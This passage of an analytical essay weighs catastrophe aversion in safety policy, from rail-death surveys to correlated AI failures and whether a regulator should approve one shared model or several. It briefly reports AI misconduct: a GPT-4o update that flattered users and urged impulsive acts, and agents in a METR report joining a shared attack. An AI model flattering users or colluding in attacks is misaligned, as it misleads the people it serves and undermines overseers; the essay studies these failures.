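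The rail industry stopped using separate values for large and small accidents in 2003. In 2006 it tested this decision with two surveys, one of 1,033 people in their homes and one of 1,957 people online. Respondents valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18 times as highly as preventing a death in an accident with one victim. For a death in a large tunnel fire, the ratio was 1.11. Covey, Robinson and colleagues conclude in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (2010) that the premium for large accidents was not significant. The victim's behaviour mattered much more. Respondents valued preventing the death of a drunk adult who fell from a platform a third as highly as preventing the death of a passenger who had behaved responsibly.

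The Underground and rail questions mostly concern how deaths are grouped into accidents, and a curve over total deaths doesn't depend on that grouping. The answers are therefore relevant to a rule that weights each accident by its size, but they don't show whether people would prefer a predictable yearly total to an unpredictable one.

### Estimating the curve

A few researchers have tried to measure how the harm of $d$ deaths grows with $d$. They assume the harm is proportional to $d^\gamma$, so if $\gamma$ is below one, each further death adds less harm than the one before.

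Marcus Abrahamsson and Henrik Johansson in 2006, and Rheinberger in 2010, used a chain of questions in which each answer set up the next question. Suppose a respondent considers an even chance of 10 or 30 deaths as bad as an even chance of $x$ or 20 deaths when $x$ is 18. For her, going from 10 deaths to 18 is as bad as going from 20 to 30. The interviewer then replaces 10 with 18 and asks again. If she now answers 28, going from 18 deaths to 28 is as bad as going from 10 to 18, though it adds ten deaths rather than eight. Both gambles in each comparison use the same probabilities, so her answers don't depend on how well she judges probabilities. In both studies, most people's answers, like hers, implied an exponent below one.

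Rheinberger also asked people to choose between road safety policies that varied in the frequency of accidents and the number of deaths. He estimated an exponent of 0.84, which makes six deaths about 4.5 times as bad as one. If the same exponent held for a thousand deaths, they would be about 330 times as bad as one, compared with 32 times for the curve $-\sqrt{d}$. But the choices involved only one to six deaths a year, so the figure for a thousand is an extrapolation. The hazard experts in the study weren't averse to catastrophe either.

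Two studies found the opposite. Philippe Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French officials what probability of an accident with 100 deaths, or with 1,000, would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with ten deaths. An official who counted only expected deaths would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The officials' answers implied strong catastrophe aversion. But they were responsible for local safety, so they may have been thinking about their duties or the consequences for their offices.

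In 2006 Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity, including the risk of a nuclear accident that would kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents paid attention to how many people an accident would kill but not to how likely it was. Rheinberger and Treich classify this as catastrophe aversion, but it may only show that people ignored the probabilities. Someone who would pay as much to remove a 1 in a million chance of disaster as to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance hasn't compared either risk with a certain loss of the same expected size.

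### Why large numbers lose their force

In an influential 1997 paper, the psychologist David Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found that people became less sensitive to the number of lives a programme would save as the number at risk grew. They called this effect "psychophysical numbing" and compared it to Weber's law, which describes how people react less and less to equal increases in a stimulus such as light or weight. It could explain why an accident with 1,000 deaths seems less than ten times as bad as one with 100.

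Rheinberger and Treich include the numbing study among the 13 results for catastrophe acceptance, but its finding concerns how people value saving a given number of lives when more people are in danger. It does not directly compare options with the same expected deaths. Without that study, the serum question and the Underground survey, the list still has ten results for acceptance and three for aversion. Counting results is a crude method, though, because it gives the 22 French officials the same weight as several hundred students.

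Dread could push people the other way. A nuclear accident is frightening, unfamiliar and beyond its victims' control, while drivers know the roads and feel they have some control. This may be why Itaoka's respondents seemed averse to catastrophe and Rheinberger's did not. If so, the surveys partly measured attitudes to nuclear power and driving. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed the extra value people placed on Underground safety to control, voluntariness and responsibility. Under the later averaging method, however, a death on the Underground was worth only 1.16 times a death on the road, down from 1.51.

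People also tend to overweight small probabilities when they gamble with money. If they did the same with lives, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would seem larger than it is, and surveys should find more catastrophe aversion. The surveys mostly find less, so Rheinberger and Treich suspect that other psychological effects are stronger.

Accountability is another possible reason. When Rheinberger questioned his participants afterwards, they said that the planner should answer for a series of small accidents, but they considered rare large ones random. Unlike numbing, this is an argument. If someone dies at the same junction every month, officials have had many chances to fix it. The argument doesn't always hold, though, because engineers can often foresee a rare disaster, and officials who ignore their warnings are responsible too.

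### Experiments with money and well-being

Researchers can't run these experiments with real deaths, but they can use real money. Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment in which people were willing to pay more to insure against losses that were independent of other people's than against losses that everyone shared. They apparently minded a loss less when others lost too, which fits a preference for a shared fate.

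More recent work has mostly continued in this direction. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) found that most subjects sought fair chances and also adjusted how much risk they took to avoid unequal results. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues found that subjects most often chose fair chances before the uncertainty was resolved, but switched to fair outcomes afterwards. A planner who did the same would need a way to bind herself to the result of a lottery.

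*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, April 2025) reports a survey of 300 people matched to the UK population by age, sex and party preference. Participants chose between certain and risky levels of life satisfaction, both for themselves and for society. Most had concave utility over life satisfaction and disliked inequality in society more than risk to themselves, whatever their politics.

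The curve applies to how well each person's life goes, not to the number of deaths, so it isn't evidence of catastrophe aversion. Under Fleurbaey's criterion, a concave curve over individual welfare makes the planner accept catastrophes. The newer studies strengthen the evidence that people care about both chances and outcomes, but they don't change the conclusion about large death tolls.

### From survey answers to policy

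A planner who gives large accidents extra weight because the public demands it relies on a factual claim that surveys can disprove. The claim seems to be false for rail accidents in Britain, and the rail industry was right to take this into account. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Most participants were American or European, and most questions involved fewer than 1,000 people. Respondents also considered each problem in isolation, took the unfamiliar role of a planner, and did not have to pay for their choices.

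The planner could not learn which attitude is right from more and better surveys. If she follows the majority in the disease problem, she must choose the gamble when her advisers describe the outcomes as deaths and the certain result when they describe the same outcomes as lives saved. She needs some other reason to prefer one answer, or to set both aside.

She also needs to know why people answered as they did. If they favoured preventing small accidents because they doubted that spending on large ones would work, she should ask engineers whether that doubt is justified. If they gave less weight to the thousandth death because they could no longer picture the victims, she has little reason to do the same, since the thousandth victim loses as much as the first. The belief that officials are more to blame for repeated accidents is a moral claim, which she can examine like any other.

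Jones-Lee and Spackman defend the cost-benefit principle that public spending should reflect the preferences of the people it affects, which gives the planner a reason to ask what people would pay to protect themselves, their families and their town. But a person asked to play the planner may give a different answer, because she is judging what is good for strangers. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff object to functions of the death toll because the same number of deaths can have very different effects on society. Their objection also applies to curves fitted to survey answers. An exponent estimated from choices about one to six road deaths a year can't be applied to a disaster that would leave a region without hospitals.

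## Evidence that AI systems fail together

When many people rely on the same AI model, or on models with the same faults, one fault can harm many of them at once. Nobody has measured the correlation between deaths caused by AI systems. The evidence comes from a few incidents, models' wrong answers on tests, and automated decisions such as whom to interview for a job. Correlated errors on a test need not imply correlated deaths, because a wrong answer causes a death only if somebody relies on it in a dangerous situation and nobody catches the mistake.

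Researchers describe three different patterns in similar terms. One fault may affect many users of one model, different models may make the same mistake, or every system a person deals with may fail her. If every lender's software rejects the same applicant, the decisions about her are correlated, but her rejection doesn't necessarily make anyone else's more likely.

### One fault and many users

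On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

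OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later wrote of its responsibility "with so many people depending on a single system for guidance". OpenAI did not estimate in either post how many people the update harmed.

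A shared fault can dominate the total harm even if it hurts only a small fraction of users. Suppose 500 million people use a model, and each normally has a 1 in a million chance of being seriously harmed by it in a year. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a bad update that raises everyone's risk to 1 in 10,000. The model then seriously harms about 500 people in a normal year and about 50,000 in a bad one, for an average of 995 a year. The correlation between any two users is only about 0.00005, but the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 4,900. If users faced the same average risk independently, the standard deviation would be about 32.

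Driverless cars have failed together more visibly. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights or in the middle of intersections. Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, but it was unclear how many were on the road.

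Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from staff before it proceeds. This precaution had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 1,000 arrive together, the last car waits ten minutes, however well it can drive. Waymo paused its service and began updating the whole fleet so that cars would need less help in a power cut.

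Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put more emphasis on the risk of cars losing contact with their remote staff, because the outage had also disrupted mobile networks. It warned that hundreds of cars could stop moving during an earthquake, flood or fire. On either explanation, something other than the driving software linked the cars' failures, so testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem.

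Copies of a model can also influence each other directly. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents exchanging messages had joined the same attack.

Official bodies have warned for several years about reliance on a few models. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) note in *Picking on the Same Person* that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shared their concern about foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers and more correlated markets among the ways AI could threaten financial stability. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, warned that a fault in a widely used model could disrupt several critical sectors at once. These warnings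 describe a plausible mechanism but give no estimate of how often it will cause harm.

### Different models and the same mistakes

Using different models protects people from a common fault only if the models fail on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

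The average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

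Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added almost 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This could make faults harder to find when one model grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

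But agreement on wrong answers doesn't measure how often models are wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When several missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

How often all the models fail on the same item is more relevant to the worst case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

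Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The denominator is the bracket $1+(n-1)r$ from the variance of total deaths, and dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent votes with the same relative spread. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli reports 5.8 for human annotators. A similar calculation in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives about 1.6 independent evaluations for five models, but it uses the models' responses, so some of the agreement may be on correct answers.

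*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested a larger and newer group of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on about 2% of problems. As in the three-person example from Bernard and colleagues, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all members of a group fail at once.

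| | Models | Task | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Logical relations between sentences | 51 of 1,000 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | Law, multiple choice | 1.6% |
| Chen | 67 | Mathematics | 17 of 330 |
| Chen | 18 | Competitive programming | 5 of 63 |
| Chen | 52 | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 |

Chen's explanation is that there are some questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5% of questions, and each model independently has a 20% chance of error on the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 8.8% of questions, and ten models are all wrong on about 5%. Adding more models cannot reduce this rate below 5%.

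The count of zero joint failures for multiple-choice science may be misleading, because with 52 models at least one is likely to guess correctly. If all of them guessed among four options, the chance that every guess was wrong would be less than one in a million. Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, and every model then failed the same ten. This version is closer to ordinary use, because users rarely give a chatbot a list of options, but a panel of AI models marked the answers. All of Chen's counts of joint failures are small, and an error in the answer key would also count as a failure of every model.

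### How much is just difficulty?

Two models can have correlated errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models always get half the questions right, and on the other half each independently has a 50% chance of being right. Each model is wrong on 25% of all questions, so if their errors were uncorrelated, both would be wrong on 6.25%. Instead, both are wrong on 12.5%, and their errors have a correlation of 1/3, even though neither model's answer affects the other's.

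Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with this in mind. They modelled the probability that model $j$ handles item $i$ correctly as

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how strongly ability affects the result, and $\Phi$ converts the sum into a probability. Once they allowed items to differ in difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

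However, Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed uncorrelated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, because some of these could answer questions that had looked hard for every model. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of shared errors. Among the more varied models on Hugging Face, they still found clusters that matched the models' developers, and they concluded that some of the similarity was real.

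Kohli measured each item's difficulty independently, by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. This measure explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. That suggests a large shared component, but human disagreement may not capture which items are hard for models.

Different models may all get a question wrong because it is hard or because they learned the same falsehood. Either way, if thousands of people ask them that question, all of those people are misled, so the cause matters less for estimating how many people a mistake will affect. The cause matters more for prevention, including the choice between one system and several, because training models differently can't help much with a question that no model could answer.

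In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for signs that two models would fail differently. They collected texts written by 38 models and measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' texts together than separately. The more space joint compression saves, the more patterns the texts share. Pairs whose texts shared fewer patterns also shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. A chance-corrected score for shared mistakes fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The correction accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but not for some questions being harder, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the remaining 0.086.

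### From test questions to people

Most of these studies compare different models on the same question. But people usually ask different questions, so the number of victims also depends on whether a model that fails one person is likely to fail the next.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether LLMs tend to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups when one model answered each question independently, but they appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, little structure remained beyond overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model.

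This is some evidence against hidden links between unrelated questions, but it doesn't rule out a common fault. If a model always gives the same dangerous advice, asking it again won't reveal a correlation, because the fault is there every time. A model's overall skill can also link users' outcomes. If nobody knows whether an update has made the model better or worse, everyone who uses it shares that uncertainty. The effect of shared prompts suggests that a company could also create a common cause of failure by starting every conversation with the same instructions.

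There is a little direct evidence from people's work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI coding assistants have led programmers to adopt the same arbitrary defaults, such as 42 as a random seed, though their broader approaches still vary. In competitions with more similar entries, scores as a group fell further from the public leaderboard to the private one. This is correlation across people, which the tests don't measure. However, the loss was in competition scores, and entries can be similar for reasons other than AI.

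### One person failed by every system

The debate about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm, began with hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers who all adopt a more accurate algorithm can make worse decisions on average than if they had judged applicants separately, even if no change in conditions makes the algorithm fail. They also discussed the worry that every employer might reject an applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks low.

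To measure this risk, Bommasani and colleagues divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio above one means that the systems tend to fail the same people. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how the developers adapted it.

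Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and sentiment in text. In one test with spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Joint failures were more common than independent errors would produce in all 11 datasets.

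Improvements to AI systems mostly helped people who already had a system that worked for them. When one system improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on examples that both competitors had got wrong, although such examples made up 27% of the ones it could have improved on. But people also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' results on a set of skin disease images were even more alike than those of the AI models.

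This pattern affects risk differently from a fault that hits many users at once. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a tumour, three systems check every patient, and each system misses 10% of tumours. Suppose also that a patient dies only if all three systems miss her tumour, and that different patients' results are independent. If the systems' errors are also independent of each other, the expected number of deaths is one, compared with 100 if all three always miss the same tumours. The total in the second case still typically varies by only about ten either side of 100, so correlated decisions here mainly increase expected deaths rather than create a small chance of a huge disaster. If the systems tend to miss tumours in a recognisable group of patients, individual risks also become less equal.

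Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in a hiring simulation. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been poor candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, nevertheless doubt that monoculture makes this kind of exclusion more likely, though Raghavan helped start the debate. One reason is that firms still have to fill their vacancies. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that about the same number of people get jobs under monoculture, and that those hired have more offers to choose from. In a second simulation, with one job per firm, successful applicants did get jobs they liked better when all the firms used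 one model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that Peng and Garg also found more variable outcomes for high-risk individuals. In the hiring market that *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models, monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

These arguments don't apply to medical diagnosis or safety warnings. If every firm rejects one applicant, somebody else gets the job, but if every system misses a patient's tumour, no other patient benefits.

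## One shared AI system or several

Nobody seems to have applied Keeney's theorem to AI in print. The closest work is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two firms racing to build artificial general intelligence and cites Bernard and colleagues in passing. The leading firm deploys its system once the expected gain covers its own expected loss from a catastrophe. A social planner would also count the follower's loss, so she would require a larger gain before deploying. This result follows from adding up everyone's expected losses and doesn't depend on whether she dislikes large simultaneous losses or unequal risks.

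Stefánsson thinks that we lack even comparative probabilities for human extinction caused by AI, since experts' figures are only guesses. We therefore can't use Keeney's definition of catastrophic risk to classify this risk. The theory is easier to apply to a more ordinary failure of a widely used system. The example below uses made-up numbers.

### Three ways to serve a million people

Suppose a million people use AI software that checks whether their medicines are safe to take together. A good model has a 1% chance each year of a serious fault, and a fault kills 1 in 1,000 of the model's users that year. A regulator can approve one good model for everybody, or ten equally good models that serve 100,000 people each and fail independently. If only one good model exists, she can still provide variety by also approving nine weaker models, each with a 2% chance of a fault.

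| | Single model | Ten equal models | One good model and nine weaker ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Individual risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 for 100,000 people, 2 in 100,000 for the rest |
| Deaths from each faulty model | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one fault | 1% | 9.6% | 17.5% |
| Chance of 200 deaths or more | 1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Chance of 1,000 deaths | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

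The single model and the ten equal models give everyone the same risk and have the same expected deaths, so the regulator can't use risk equity or expected deaths to choose between them. Dividing the users among ten models makes at least one fault almost ten times as likely, but each fault would kill a tenth as many people. Her choice therefore depends on the curve she uses to weigh total deaths.

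The weaker models make the choice harder because, compared with the single model, they double the risk for 900,000 people and reduce it for nobody. A regulator who approves them overrides everyone's interest in their own survival to make 1,000 deaths in one year practically impossible. She also makes 200 or more deaths slightly more likely.

People usually associate this trade-off with algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* describes the common view that a more accurate shared algorithm improves decisions in normal conditions but can do far worse after an unexpected shock. As noted earlier, though, variety can help even without a shock, so the nine additional expected deaths are an assumption of the example, not a general effect of variety.

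### How averse to catastrophe the regulator must be

Suppose the harm of $d$ deaths is $d^g$, so that the regulator is averse to catastrophe if $g$ is greater than one. To keep the calculation simple, treat the number of deaths from each fault as fixed. The single model has an expected harm of $0.01 \times 1000^g$. If the regulator scores each fault separately, the good model and its nine weaker companions have an expected harm of $0.19 \times 100^g$. This is the smaller of the two when

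$$10^g > 19, \quad\text{or}\quad g > \log_{10} 19 \approx 1.28.$$

If she instead applies the curve to the yearly total, she must allow for two or more faults in the same year, which raises the threshold only to about 1.30. The table gives the expected harm of the yearly total, with the single model's harm set to 1.

| Exponent $g$ | Single model | Ten equal models | One good model and nine weaker ones |
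|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1 | 1.43 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.90 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With Rheinberger's survey estimate of 0.84 for the exponent, the single model is best. With an exponent of 1.1, which was enough to support Sunstein's priority, the ten equal models are better than the single model, but the weaker ones are not. With an exponent of 2, which corresponds to the slope of the old Dutch guide values for group risk, using several models is better by a wide margin, even if it nearly doubles expected deaths.

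More generally, if dividing users equally among $m$ models multiplies expected deaths by $k$, and the regulator scores each fault separately, variety is worth it when

$$g > 1 + \frac{\log k}{\log m}.$$

Suppose she could add only one weaker model to the good one, with half a million users each. Expected deaths would rise by 50% instead of 90%, but a fault would still kill 500 people. The threshold is then about 1.58, so adding one weaker model is harder to justify than adding nine.

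### What the four views recommend

A regulator who counts only expected deaths is indifferent between the single model and the ten equal models, and she rejects the weaker ones.

Someone who puts equal chances first reaches the same conclusions if she scores equality separately. If she instead follows Keeney and expresses her concern for equality through a convex utility function, she prefers the single model to the ten equal ones. With utility $-\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ deaths, the ten equal models are about three times as bad as the single model, although everyone's risk is the same under both.

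A regulator who wants equal outcomes also slightly prefers the single model. Even a faulty model leaves 99.9% of its users alive, so sharing one does little to make people's outcomes more equal. Under Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root, she would switch to the ten equal models if they prevented just 0.005 expected deaths. She rejects the weaker models because of the extra deaths.

The catastrophe-averse regulator always prefers the ten equally good models to the single one, but she accepts the weaker models only if her exponent is above about 1.3. When equally good models are available, using them satisfies her and barely compromises anyone else's aims, except those of people who accept Keeney's convex curve. The serious disagreement is about how many extra deaths to accept in order to use several models instead of one.

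This all assumes that a fault is equally likely to kill any user. If it affects only the 10% of users who take a certain drug, and still kills 1,000 people, their risk is 1 in 10,000 and everyone else's is zero. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly argues that cutting annual US road deaths from about 40,000 to 10,000 would not be enough to make driverless cars socially acceptable if the remaining risk were concentrated in "hot spots". Dividing users among ten models would not help the people who take the drug if every model had the same weakness.

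### Faults that all the models share

The ten models may have learned from the same medical textbook, including its mistakes. Suppose half of a good model's fault risk comes from a shared source like this. Then there is a 0.5% chance that all ten models fail together and kill 1,000 people, and approving a hundred models instead of ten would not reduce it. Individual risks and expected deaths stay the same, but using several models now removes only half of the risk of a large disaster.

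If $c$ is the common share of the good model's fault risk, and the regulator again scores each fault separately, counting a common fault as one event, the weaker models are worth adding only when

$$g > 1 + \log_{10}\frac{1.9-c}{1-c}.$$

| Common share of the good model's fault risk | Chance of 1,000 deaths with ten equal models | Exponent needed to justify the weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero | 1.28 |
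| 25% | 0.25% | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.45 |
| 75% | 0.75% | 1.66 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 2.00 |

The correlated test errors described earlier suggest that the common share is above zero, but the regulator can't infer from them what it would be for a medicine checker. An experiment with AI-written software shows how a common fault can arise. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 people independently wrote a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The new study used AI coding agents instead of people, built on 23 models and writing in three programming languages.

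Ron and colleagues ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had trouble deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in every language.

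Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. A clearer specification could prevent such failures in every program at once, so the regulator should look for correctable common sources before she pays for more variety. She can't find them just by counting joint failures, because failures that look different can have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore also analyzes the faults manually.

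*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. It concludes that using more providers does not address the main source of correlated failure, but leaves open whether this holds outside finance. Tieman and Markou recommend that auditors measure how similarly models behave and check whether those measurements predict the failures that matter.

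### When nobody knows the common share

If the regulator knows how often each model fails but not how often they fail together, the worst case is that all ten equal models always fail together. They then have the same 1% chance of killing 1,000 people as the single model, so a regulator who goes only by the worst case is indifferent between the two options. That indifference is a poor reason not to diversify, because for a catastrophe-averse regulator the ten models are never worse than the single model and are better unless they always fail together.

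The weaker models look much worse under the same rule. In their worst case, there is a 1% chance that all ten models fail and another 1% chance that only the nine weaker ones do. With $g = 2$, the expected harm is 18,100, compared with 10,000 for the single model. A regulator who plans for the worst case will not accept weaker models for the sake of variety, however averse she is to catastrophe.

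Better estimates will be hard to get. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions, points out that no loss records exist for estimating how AI catastrophes cluster. It suggests using cloud outages, attacks through widely used software components, and faulty model updates as substitutes.

According to USC Gould School of Law, the legal scholar Gregory Keating has observed that insurers are retreating from AI coverage because a fault in shared software could cause losses everywhere at once. If everyone uses the single model, an insurer needs enough capital to pay a thousand claims in one year, but it needs far less if claims are likely to come in hundreds. This need for capital explains why the insurer is averse to catastrophe, even if the thousandth death is no worse than the first. The regulator should still take that aversion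 into account if a large disaster would bankrupt the insurer and leave the victims' families without compensation.

### Releasing a model in stages

Stefánsson suggests that when probabilities are unknown, we might postpone a decision or choose an option that lets us respond to new evidence. A staged release does some of both, because the company gives a new model to a small group first and extends it to everyone else if nothing goes wrong.

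Suppose 10,000 of the million people use the new model for 12 weeks. If it is faulty, it kills an average of about 2.3 of them in that time, and there is a 90% chance of at least one death. If a death always reveals the fault, the company withdraws the model before the other 990,000 people receive it. Expected deaths fall from ten to about one, and the chance of 1,000 deaths falls from 1% to 0.1%. No view about equality or catastrophe gives a reason to object to this reduction.

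The first users bear more risk than everyone else, about 3.3 in a million compared with 1 in a million. If the company draws them by lot, everyone has the same risk before the draw. If it always starts with the same hospital or the same town, the people there have reason to complain.

The main drawback is delay. If the new model would save more than about 39 lives a year by catching dangerous combinations that the old one misses, a 12-week wait leads to more deaths than it prevents. The company can shorten the wait by enlarging the first group. Three weeks with 40,000 people provide as much experience of the model as 12 weeks with 10,000, with the same expected number of deaths in the test. But a short test is more likely to miss a fault that develops slowly, such as one that harms people only after months on the wrong dose.

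The assumed 90% is also optimistic. Some people taking several medicines die anyway, so one death may not reveal a problem. The flattering version of GPT-4o had passed a small trial, and Waymo's procedure for dark traffic lights had worked in smaller power cuts. A small trial also can't reveal a problem that appears only when everybody uses the system.

Testing can also miss rare faults. Ron and colleagues accepted programs only if they passed 200 random tests, yet 21 of the 48 accepted programs later failed on at least one of a million inputs. A program that fails 419 times in a million has only an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests. The company therefore needs to keep the old model available after the full release and have a way to switch everyone back quickly.

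### Assigning people at random

A lottery can also equalize risks when some models are better than others. If the regulator assigns people by lot to the one good model and the nine weaker ones, everyone has a risk of 1.9 in 100,000 before the draw. But the expected number of deaths is still 19, deaths still come in batches of 100, and everyone's risk is higher than with the single model.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries for a different problem, in which there isn't enough of something for everyone who has a claim to it, such as doses of a drug in a hospital. But a software company can usually give everybody the better model. Fairness is a reason for the regulator to draw lots once she has decided to use the weaker models, but it isn't a reason to use them.

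Random assignment is more useful with the ten equal models, where it affects who dies together. Suppose the users live in ten towns of 100,000 people. If each town has its own model, a fault kills 100 people in one town. If the regulator assigns each person to a model at random, a fault kills about ten people in every town. The total is the same, but with random assignment a town is less likely to lose most of its doctors.

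Using several models also makes faults easier to detect. Suppose ten models each serve 100,000 people, and in each group about 100 people normally die each year from bad combinations of medicines, give or take about ten by chance. If a faulty model doubled the deaths in its own group and the other nine groups were unchanged, officials could rule out a nationwide cause such as a new drug. They could not make this comparison if everyone used the same model.

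The drawback of assigning models at random is that patients can't choose. A patient may have good reason to want a model that understands her language or has more information about her illness. If different models suit different patients, random assignment could increase expected deaths.

### Adding an independent fallback

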